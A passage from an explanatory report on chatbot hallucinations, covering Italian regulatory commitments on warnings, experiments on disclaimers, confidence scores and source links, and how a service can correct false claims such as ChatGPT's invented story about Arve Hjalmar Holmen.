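All three notices link to terms of service in Italian. Mistral added a warning to its terms against treating the output as the only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. DeepSeek also promised an extra notice in answers on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance, asking users to check the answer's accuracy. Whether that notice appears depends on the subject, not on how likely the particular answer is to be wrong.

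The authority preferred DeepSeek's new wording to the old because it is in Italian, contains a direct request for users to check the answers, includes the word "always" and mentions inaccuracies explicitly. The authority also approved of the lettering's colour, font and size. These judgements are sensible, but the decision cites no test of whether users notice the new text or check more answers because of it.

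AGCM praised Mistral's notices on both the website and the app for clearly inviting users to check the answers, but only the website's notice does so. Mistral cut the invitation from the app's notice to save space.

A warning shown before sign-up fits the authority's theory best, because people choose a service then. DeepSeek and NOVA AI promised to put a warning there. Mistral promised links on its sign-up and log-in pages, which help only the people who open them. However, Le Chat also shows its permanent notice to people who haven't logged in.

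The authority also thought users could not tell whether NOVA AI combined the answers of several models or passed on the answer of one. AGCM's press release *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) says that NOVA AI agreed to make clear that it does not aggregate or process the chatbots' responses. The difference matters for reliability because users who believe that several models contributed to an answer may assume that the models' answers were checked against each other.

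The authority closed all three cases without finding an infringement or imposing a fine, but the commitments are binding. If a company breaks them, the authority can reopen the case and fine it €10,000 to €10 million. For repeated breaches, it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days.

The companies' reports were due between about April and August 2026, depending on when the authority notified each company. None seems to be public. In the press release of 30 April, the authority said that permanent warnings were now in place below the chat windows, but NOVA AI still had time to make its changes. Anyone can check whether a warning is on the screen, but it is much harder to check whether DeepSeek has kept its other promise, to make fewer errors.

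### DeepSeek's promise to reduce errors

DeepSeek set out this commitment in DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025). It has three phases:

- Before and during the first stage of training, DeepSeek filters low-quality text out of the training data.
- In later training, it uses specially written questions and answers, and a reward model that penalises hallucinations.
- When the service is running, users can switch on a web search that gives priority to authoritative sources.

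DeepSeek also promised workshops on Italian consumer law for its staff. The authority welcomed the plan as an investment in reducing hallucinations at their source, but accepted that no company can yet eliminate them.

These are reasonable methods, but the document gives no current error rate, target or test. It also describes several of the measures as already done, such as writing the questions and answers and adding the web search. PPC Land notes that DeepSeek has to confirm only that it has carried out the measures, so it could keep its promise without lowering its error rate.

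The authority could have asked for a before-and-after test in Italian. Suppose 10% of answers to a representative set of questions were wrong at the start, and DeepSeek hoped to cut that to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need to mark this many answers in each round:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93] ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

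That would take a small team a few weeks, and it would have turned a description of DeepSeek's engineering into a checkable claim.

### A label in India and vanishing health warnings

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry advised online platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to the public, and to label these models' output as possibly unreliable. Two weeks later it replaced this advice with a version that no longer asked them to get permission but kept the label. The ministry suggested a pop-up or something similar to tell users explicitly that the output might be wrong.

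A pop-up is harder to miss than small print below a chat window, but people dismiss it once and don't see it when they read later answers. The bigger weakness is that the label applies only if a company considers its own model under-tested or unreliable, and few companies will. The Italian approach avoids this problem because every language model can hallucinate, so every chatbot needs the warning.

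Warnings can disappear from one generation of models to the next if the model is left to write them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to successive generations of models and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% for 2022 models to about 1% for 2025 models. The newer models were more accurate and may have needed fewer disclaimers, but they still made mistakes.

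This weakens Mistral's argument that Le Chat's answers already include advice on when to check. Such advice can disappear with the next version of the model without anyone deciding to remove it, whereas a notice shown by the service's software stays until somebody takes it down.

Software can still put a warning where few users will see it. In February 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave medical advice without an immediate warning. The warning appeared only after users clicked "Show more", below the additional text and in smaller, lighter type. Someone who read only the first few lines would have missed it, though seeing it might not have changed what they did.

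### Whether general warnings work

The largest recent experiment, in Zhou, Tu and colleagues' *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), compares a short disclaimer with a much longer warning. The researchers recruited 500 American adults and preregistered their hypotheses. Of these adults, 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below some sample chats about health. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. After five seconds, participants had to say how important the risk was and whether they had known about it.

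Everyone then read the same five chats, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness, and answered 11 questions about how far they trusted chatbots with health information. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.13 in the group with the short disclaimer and 2.73 in the groups with cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining why language models make such errors had no clear additional effect.

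The cards did not make people more confident overall in deciding when to use a chatbot, although the researchers had also expected that effect. Average confidence was 3.97 with the short disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who already understood language models well, however, the cards were associated with higher confidence. People who understood the models least initially trusted them most, and the cards brought their trust closer to everyone else's.

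Participants' comments suggest why. Many resolved to verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how, and some became suspicious of AI altogether.

Lower trust is an improvement only if people stop accepting wrong answers and still accept right ones. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes and didn't require anyone to accept or reject an answer, so their experiment can't show whether the cards led to appropriate reliance. It also can't show what "AI can make mistakes" achieves compared with no warning, because every group received that disclaimer or something stronger. Few providers could make users work through a series of cards before every session. The result shows that a detailed warning can change attitudes once, immediately after people read it.

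Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, did include a condition with no disclaimer, but the study is small. Its 52 participants, most of them highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings to short pieces of advice. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Disclaimer | Average influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small, at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold, at the end | 3.40 |
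| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

The differences were not statistically significant. Participants who saw no disclaimer also reported that it had moderately influenced them, so the question can't have measured a disclaimer's influence. Some participants commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest and so more trustworthy. This effect is worth testing, but a few comments are not enough to establish that disclaimers create overconfidence, which is the claim in the study's title. The ratings also don't show where a warning should go.

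Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council, an American non-profit that runs public-service campaigns, showed people sample notices and had them highlight the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. About 1.5 people marked "AI can make mistakes" as helpful for every one who marked it as unhelpful. For "Verify the results", the ratio was 4 to 1. The researchers advise companies to avoid repeating vague warnings and to give clear instructions for checking.

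A phrase that people like may still not change what they do. Respondents also liked being told that AI is constantly improving, and the researchers recommend saying so. That may help a company's image, but it doesn't help someone decide whether today's answer about her benefits is right.

The survey's open questions are more useful. Of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, though people may well exaggerate how often they do. About one in nine said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, which won't catch a plausible error on an unfamiliar subject. Others said checking defeats the purpose of using AI. Several wanted information that the warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't include: how to check quickly, how often the AI is wrong and which subjects it is most reliable on.

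### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose the council's assistant carries the notice "AI can make mistakes". The council could replace it with this:

> Our AI assistant gets about 3 answers in 100 wrong. Before you act on an answer about benefits, housing or debt, check the rule and the deadline on the council page it links to, or call us. **How we tested it**

The first change is the error rate. Residents can see how often the assistant is wrong, as some people in the survey wanted, and compare it with another service that has published a similar test. The council can honestly give a single figure because its assistant covers a limited range of subjects and staff have marked 1,000 of its answers. Few companies could do this for a general chatbot, because people ask it about everything. If the council starts to withhold doubtful answers, it will need to measure the rate again and change the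 notice.

Naming the subjects where errors can do serious harm directs residents' checks to those answers. The assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 300 are wrong and 30 seriously so. If a vague notice persuades people to check 1,000 answers at random, and they miss no errors, they will find about 30, of which about three are serious. About 1,000 answers a day concern benefits, housing and debt. If all the serious errors are in those answers, checking those 1,000 instead would find all 30. Residents won't check every one, but each check will be about ten times as likely to prevent serious harm.

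The notice then tells people what to do. Participants in the card experiment often left with only a vague intention to verify things, so the council names the rule and the deadline, either of which an answer may leave out. The notice puts the council's page before the phone call because the benefits office couldn't cope if even a third of people with such questions rang.

The phrase "before you act" limits checking to answers that users plan to act on, where it is worth the effort. Someone who is only curious about how housing benefit works can skip it. The notice ends with a link to the published test because including the details would make the notice too long.

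The council should display the notice permanently below the box where residents type, in the same size text as the answers, and also show it before a resident's first question. The notice should be in the language of the conversation, so that someone who asks in Polish can read it. If the full text doesn't fit on a phone, the council should drop the error rate and keep the instruction. Mistral did the reverse in its app.

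The new notice's figure of "about 3 in 100" may sound so low that people stop checking answers. To find out, the council can randomly assign volunteers to see no notice, the old one or the new one, then show them all the same mixture of right and wrong answers. It should count how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects. If the new notice doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers accepted, or if it leads people to reject too many more right ones, the council should rewrite it again. This test won't show whether any notice protects the council in court.

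## Showing confidence and sources beside each answer

A general warning is the same for every answer, so it can't show users which answers to doubt. To do that, a system has to show something beside each answer that is specific to it, such as a confidence score or a link to a source. People say they want these displays, but in experiments many participants ignored them, and some displays led participants to accept more wrong answers.

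### Six kinds of display

Suppose a resident asks when she has to apply for a council tax reduction, and the assistant answers "30 June".

| Display | What the resident would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "85% confident" | She has to guess what the number measures |
| High or low label | "Low confidence" | "Low" has no fixed meaning |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but I think it is 30 June" | Its effect depends on the phrasing |
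| Highlighting | "30 June" in a shaded box | It may mark doubt about the wording, not the date |
| Source link | A link to the council tax page | She has to open the page and find the rule |
| Quoted evidence | "Applications must reach us by 30 June", with a link | It takes up space, and the quotation may leave out an exception |

The first four methods depend on a confidence score, so they can be no better than the score. The resident may learn from them that she should check the date, but not where to check it. A link shows her where to look, and a quotation lets her compare the date with the rule in a few seconds.

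Labels are easy to misread. In the invented example used earlier to choose a threshold, 80 of every 1,000 answers fell below 90% confidence, and 53 of those 80 were right. If the council showed these 80 answers with a "low confidence" label instead of withholding them, a resident who took the label to mean "probably wrong" would be mistaken about two-thirds of the time.

Small changes in phrasing matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

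### Trust, checking and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the assistant, and reliance is what people do with its answers. A resident who distrusts the assistant may still use the wrong date it gives her because she is in a hurry, and miss a deadline. The aim of showing confidence and sources is appropriate reliance, which means that people accept right answers and reject or check wrong ones.

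*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides the path to reliance into steps, and a display can fail at any of them. The resident first has to suspect that the date could be wrong. Then she has to check it, and the check has to succeed, which it won't if she opens last year's page. Finally, she has to act on what she found.

Their review covers 18 studies relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or citizens. All 18 looked at reliance, but the reviewers classified only six as looking at checking and two as looking at suspicion. So when a display fails, the research often can't show whether people didn't notice it, didn't bother to check the answer or checked it badly. Few of the studies tested an organisation's own chatbot with its real users.

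### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users lose when a service shows no confidence score. They calculated the model's confidence in each answer from its internal probabilities. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, without the score, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

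The models' confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.75–0.78, so they separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. People's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59–0.60, only slightly better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old, so these figures don't describe current chatbots. But users of any service that doesn't show its scores still have to judge by the text alone.

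In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and began it with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. People were also much more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

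Even so, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who rightly doubts an answer still needs a way to find a better one, which is a strong reason to show sources as well as scores.

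### What people take "85% confident" to mean

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reports three studies of these displays, all with Americans who already used AI. The researchers worked at the University of Copenhagen or Meta.

The researchers began by interviewing eight people aged 16 to 29 about designs for a chatbot that answered a question about a medicine. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer agreed with its sources. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she "wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

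These readings lead to different behaviour. A resident who takes "85% confident" as a probability expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong, and she may check the deadline. If she thinks it means the answer has already been checked, she has a reason not to check it herself. The council could spell out the meaning: "In our tests, about 85 in 100 answers with this score were right." This wording is longer, and the council would still have to find out whether residents understood it.

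The second study was a survey of 1,000 adults in May 2025. All but 39 said they checked chatbots' answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common methods. But 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. People may want to see a confidence score even if few would ask for one.

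### Six displays and 5,151 people

In the third study, an experiment in June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The questions were about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, and the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Half of the screenshot versions showed a wrong answer. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

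There were six versions of the display:

- no confidence or sources
- a high or low confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, with wording in the answer that sounded confident or doubtful

People rated how accurate they thought each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers averaged 3.78, and wrong ones averaged 3.63. The confidence label therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither had a large effect. People rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, regardless of how they were displayed.

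No two displays differed significantly on perceived accuracy after correcting for multiple comparisons. The plain label and the source icons scored slightly higher on trust than the percentage, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. These differences disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

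Confident errors reduce trust the most. One 17-year-old interviewee said he would "probably not use AI again" if a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. In the experiment, trust also fell further after high-confidence displays than after low-confidence ones. This may be partly because a high score raises trust to begin with, so people have more trust to lose.

A service that deliberately reports 70% confidence when its answers are right 85% of the time is badly calibrated, and its users will reject more right answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that providers may do better with cautious scores, but it would be preferable to show "high confidence" only on subjects where the provider has checked enough answers to justify it.

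The experiment shows little about how much people would rely on such answers, because they only judged a screenshot and made no decisions based on it. They couldn't open a source, ask a second question or look anything up, so the source icons could influence them only by their appearance. Each person also saw just one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the scores were reliable.

### What sources and explanations do to decisions

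Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured people's decisions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A made-up chatbot got half of them wrong. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three working links, some with both and some with neither. The last column is the average for right and wrong answers.

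| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Real chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the fairest comparison is between the second row and the last, which shows that adding sources to an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers by about six points.

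This test was favourable to sources because the researchers' links all worked and were relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. The links in real chatbots' answers often fail to support the claim. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with.

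People also noticed contradictions. They agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, Brazil had more than two-thirds of the continent's people, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A service could search its drafts for contradictions and point them out, but no right answer in the experiment contained one, so nobody knows how many right answers these warnings would lead people to reject.

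Another idea is to show users arguments against the answer as well as for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry exam problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
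|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument that it is right | 75% | 58% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided explanation, and they still accepted more right ones than with no explanation. With 25 people in each group, the fall from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance. For the council, a two-sided explanation might suit a question with arguments to weigh, such as whether a resident counts as living alone, but it would not suit a deadline.

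### When more detail doesn't help

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether a more detailed display leads people to check answers more carefully. Their study used 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the chatbot answered wrongly. One group saw no confidence scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on doubtful words. Everyone could open links and search the web.

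Shading the words raised agreement with the chatbot from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unshaded words then looked safe. The diagram didn't raise agreement, but people clicked on a link for 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. It apparently made some of them feel that they had already looked into the question.

None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. The group with no scores got 66% right, and the others got 62–65%. This was partly because the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident scores that models often produce. The displays also differed in how they looked and how their scores were calculated, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

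*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) went further and displayed the evidence for each claim. The software splits an answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, matches them, and shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer left out. A confidence score can't reveal those omissions. Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited two drafts about exploring Mars, one with this software and one with ordinary source links.

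Average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 with the more detailed claim-by-claim display, but reliance hardly changed. On a scale where 1 means that someone left the draft as it was, reliance was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with the claim-by-claim display. Participants also found the claim-by-claim display harder to use. The study is too small to rule out a modest effect, and its measure counts changed words, so correcting one false number would barely change the score.

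### Who checks, and what they check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and recorded which web pages they opened. Eighty-two people visited a website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 did so for none. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to check.

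Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited. People found the rest themselves, helped by a search button on the page. A council that adds links therefore can't assume that residents will use them. A quotation in the answer may reach some residents who would never click a link.

People in the experiment also made the opposite error, tending to reject correct answers when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. A friendly version of the chatbot, with emojis and enthusiastic openings, led people to agree with more wrong answers than a neutral version did, so an assistant's tone can undo some of the benefit of a display.

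In ordinary use, chatbots' answers have rarely included a source that users could inspect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from real conversations, the latest from October 2025. In about 369,000 of them, the user was replying to an answer that made a checkable claim or recommendation. Of those answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

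Both figures are rough. In a small audit, the software that looked for appeals to authority was right about two-thirds of the time, and correcting for its errors would lower the first figure to about 21%. The records are also missing some links that users probably saw. Even so, an answer that begins "according to official guidance" but includes no link sounds well sourced without giving the reader a source to check.

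Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. When the answer was hedged, they were 10% more likely to ask for evidence and 4% more likely to dispute it, relative to accepting it. These are correlations, and the records don't include whether users opened a link or searched elsewhere. Users who reply "Are you sure?" are relying on the same model that may have made the mistake.

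Blanchard and colleagues' review reaches a similar ranking. Sources and noticeable contradictions reduced reliance on wrong answers more consistently than other displays, and general warnings had the weakest and least consistent effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked promising, but the evidence is limited. No study compared topics within one experiment, so it is unclear whether residents would check an answer about eviction more carefully than one about library hours.

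### How to test a display

These experiments used different questions and chatbots, and mostly American volunteers, so the council has to test its own display, much as it would test a new warning. The test needs answers that staff have already marked for accuracy, and it has to run on a copy of the assistant so that residents using the real one don't receive planted errors.

1. Collect equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with the scores and sources the assistant gave at the time.
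2. Assign volunteers at random to see the answers with the display or without it, and keep everything else the same.
3. Give each person the same number of right and wrong answers, in random order, without saying which are which. Let them open links, search the web and ring the office, and record what they do.
4. Ask for a decision on each answer, such as whether they would apply by the date given.
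5. Count the wrong answers that each group accepted and the right ones that it rejected.
6. Tell the volunteers afterwards which answers were wrong, and give them the correct ones.

The wrong answers used to test the display should be errors that the assistant has really made. If staff invent an error, they also have to invent its confidence score, and if they give every wrong answer a low score, the display is bound to succeed. Volunteers also need a reason to judge the answers carefully. Palod and colleagues, for example, paid 25 cents for each correct judgement.

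The group without the display is essential because, if people with the display accept 55% of wrong answers, only a comparison can show whether the display lowered that share or raised it. The council should also report separately how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. Palod and colleagues calculate false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but they point out that someone can keep it low by rejecting every answer.

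### A label that only makes people suspicious

Suppose the council tests a "low confidence" label, based on a score that takes little compute to produce, and also tests a quotation from the relevant rule. Each group has 200 volunteers, and each volunteer judges five right and five wrong answers. The figures are invented.

| | No display | Low-confidence label | Quoted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 1,000 | 700 | 550 | 550 |
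| Right answers rejected, of 1,000 | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| Correct decisions, of 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,350 |

With the label, the volunteers accepted 150 fewer wrong answers but rejected 150 more right ones, so they made no more correct decisions than before. The label looks like a success only if the council counts over-reliance alone. The score behind it had marked 400 of the wrong answers and 300 of the right ones, and the volunteers rejected most of both. With the quotation, they also accepted 150 fewer wrong answers, but they didn't reject any more right ones.

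Warren and colleagues cite research by Bo and colleagues in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. A better confidence score would help only up to a point. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a well-calibrated score, but using it to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding more than half of the correct answers. Users who reject answers labelled as low-confidence likewise lose some correct answers in exchange for fewer errors.

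The label does even worse in everyday use, where far fewer than half of the answers are wrong. Of the assistant's 10,000 daily answers, 300 are wrong and 9,700 are right:

- wrong answers accepted = 300 × 0.70 = 210 without the label, and 300 × 0.55 = 165 with it
- right answers rejected = 9,700 × 0.10 = 970 without the label, and 9,700 × 0.25 = 2,425 with it

The label prevents 45 mistakes a day but leads residents to reject 1,455 more right answers, or about 32 for each mistake prevented. That could be worth it for eviction notices, if rejecting an answer means a five-minute call to the housing office, but it isn't worth it for library hours. Half the answers in the test were wrong, which may have made the volunteers warier than residents would be, so residents may reject fewer right answers than this estimate suggests. The council could check by running a smaller test with one wrong answer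 in ten.

It should also allow for the differences between people. If some volunteers check everything and others nothing, five judgements from one person contain less information than five from different people. Statisticians correct for this with:

effective number = answers ÷ [1 + (answers per person − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a value of 0.2 when they planned their experiment. With that value, the 1,000 wrong answers in each group count as about 556 independent answers (1,000 ÷ 1.8). The 15-point fall in the share of wrong answers that people accepted then has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 21 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

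Based on these results, the council should show the quoted rule beside every answer and drop the label. It could try the label again with a better score, but only for answers on benefits, housing and debt, and with the quoted rule and the office's phone number beside it.

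## Correcting false answers and deciding liability

A quoted rule beside an answer can help a resident catch a wrong deadline, but it doesn't help the people an answer is about. Suppose a resident asks the council's assistant about roofers and gets the answer that Tarn Roofing was removed from the council's approved list for overcharging. The council actually removed a different firm, Tarn & Son. The owner of Tarn Roofing hears about the answer from a customer who has cancelled a job. He has never used the assistant, so he saw no warning or source. He wants the council to stop the assistant from repeating the claim.

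### Handling a report

The council can deal with his complaint like this:

1. Accept the report from anyone, through any channel. Record the wording of the answer, the date, the model version and the documents the assistant fetched.
2. If the claim could do serious harm, block it the same day and investigate afterwards.
3. Try to reproduce the answer.
4. Find the cause and correct it.
5. Test whether the claim comes back, and add the test questions to the permanent test set.
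6. Tell the person who complained what has changed, and send a correction to anyone who received the false answer, if the logs show who they are.

A company can mishandle a complaint as soon as it arrives. In a judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, described how Google handled one. Lawyers for two publishers wrote to Google on 2 February, by letter and email, about an AI Overview that linked their clients to scams. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the overview was still making much the same claims, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A form is a sensible way to collect details, but staff who receive a complaint by another route should enter it themselves.

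Reproducing the fault takes more attempts than people expect, because a model's answers vary. If the false claim about Tarn Roofing appears in 5% of answers to a question, someone who asks 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of never seeing it. Asking 60 times cuts that chance to about 5%. The council therefore shouldn't close a complaint just because a member of staff asked the question twice and didn't see the claim. If the council has kept the log, it can check there whether the model made the claim.

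Staff should start with the resident's exact words and then try other wordings, including hostile ones. The overview in Munich appeared when people searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete suggested.

The right correction depends on the cause:

| Cause | Correction |
|---|---|
| The council's page names the wrong firm | Correct the page and any stored copies |
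| The page is right, but the assistant confused two firms | Give each firm's full name and address on the page, and test whether the assistant now separates them |
| No page covers the subject, so the model answered from its training | Add a page, or have the assistant decline such questions |
| The resident suggested the false claim and the assistant agreed | Test the assistant with users who insist on something false, and block the claim until it passes |

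After the correction, the council can ask the test questions 300 times. If the claim never appears, the true rate is probably below 1%, by the same 3 ÷ n rule. If 500 residents a year ask about roofers, that could still mean up to five false answers, so the council may want to keep a block in place. It should also check that the assistant still gives the correct information about Tarn & Son.

### Why nobody can simply delete a statement from a model

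A language model's billions of weights can together produce the false claim about Tarn Roofing, and each weight also helps to produce answers on many other subjects. A clerk therefore can't correct the claim by changing one record, as they could in a database, where every later search would return the new version.

A developer can train the model further on the correct statement, but the correction may not carry over to related questions. Suppose a model gives 1931 as the year Eastmere's bridge opened, and the developer trains it to give the correct year, 1913. The model may then give the right year when asked for it, but still give the bridge's age in 1950 as 19 years instead of 37. The extra training can also change answers about other bridges. Developers can use methods that edit single facts, but they still have to test for both problems.

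Sometimes there is no false source to delete either. A model trained on very little text about a person can still generate a plausible story from common patterns. Removing that text would leave the model with even less information about the person, and it might then generate a different false story. Training a new model without certain documents for each complaint would take far too long and cost far too much.

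### What filters and retrieval can do instead

A filter is software outside the model that checks the question, the draft answer or both. The council could have it stop every answer that mentions Tarn Roofing. This would block the accusation however the assistant worded it, but it would also stop residents from getting the firm's phone number. A filter that checked only the question would miss "Which roofers has the council dropped?" because it doesn't name the firm.

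A narrower filter could block only answers that contain both "Tarn Roofing" and "overcharging", but it would let through an answer that the firm "padded its bills". A second model could compare meanings instead of words. It would raise some false alarms, but a few hardly matter when the filter covers one complaint about one firm.

Retrieval can replace the false answer with a true one. The council can state on a web page that Tarn & Son lost its place and that Tarn Roofing is still on the list, and make sure the assistant fetches that page for questions about either firm. Google's overviews eventually included a similar correction in the Munich case, a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. A correction is more useful than silence to a customer who has already heard the rumour. But a model can misread a page, and retrieval can't help if the service doesn't search.

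The sensible order is to block the claim broadly on the first day, add the page, test the answers, and then narrow the block.

### Does blocking a statement correct it?

noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has brought this question to data-protection authorities in complaints against OpenAI. Its 2024 complaint was about a person's date of birth, which ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

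The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data-protection authority on 20 March 2025, is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But he does have three sons and come from Trondheim, where ChatGPT placed the murders, and the age gap it gave between the boys was close to the real one. When he complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply.

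noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that its results about Holmen are accurate. It also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of his data and suggested a fine. OpenAI tells users that answers may be wrong, and noyb treats this as an admission that the model can't comply with the accuracy principle. Its lawyer dismissed the notice as a "tiny disclaimer" that does not make up for spreading false information, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports.

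The accuracy principle covers both erasing and correcting wrong data. If a block reliably stops ChatGPT from discussing Holmen, the murder story does him no further harm, so he gets most of what erasure would give him. A block is a worse remedy for the person with the wrong date of birth, who wanted the date corrected, because it only withholds the date. A block that covers only certain prompts may also fail when someone words the question differently.

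OpenAI's best argument is that a model's answers are what harm people, and that the model contains no record OpenAI could rectify. noyb's best reply is that a company shouldn't have fewer duties because of how it chose to build its product. The dispute also depends on whether a model itself contains personal data, a question on which regulators have only begun to give their views.

noyb's own remedy has a difficulty. A model can give accurate details of Holmen's life only if it learns them, and a private person may not want that. It would be better for the model to abstain, by replying that it has no reliable information about him. This would remove the falsehood without adding to what the company holds.

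No authority has decided the complaint. noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, and the last update in its log is from June 2025. The Irish authority now leads the case, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was too minor to justify this. ChatGPT no longer produces the story, which noyb attributes to the addition of web search. The original conversation was still available through its link when noyb complained, so improving new answers doesn't remove old ones.

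### Three court rulings

Courts have moved faster than the data-protection authorities, and have reached different results.

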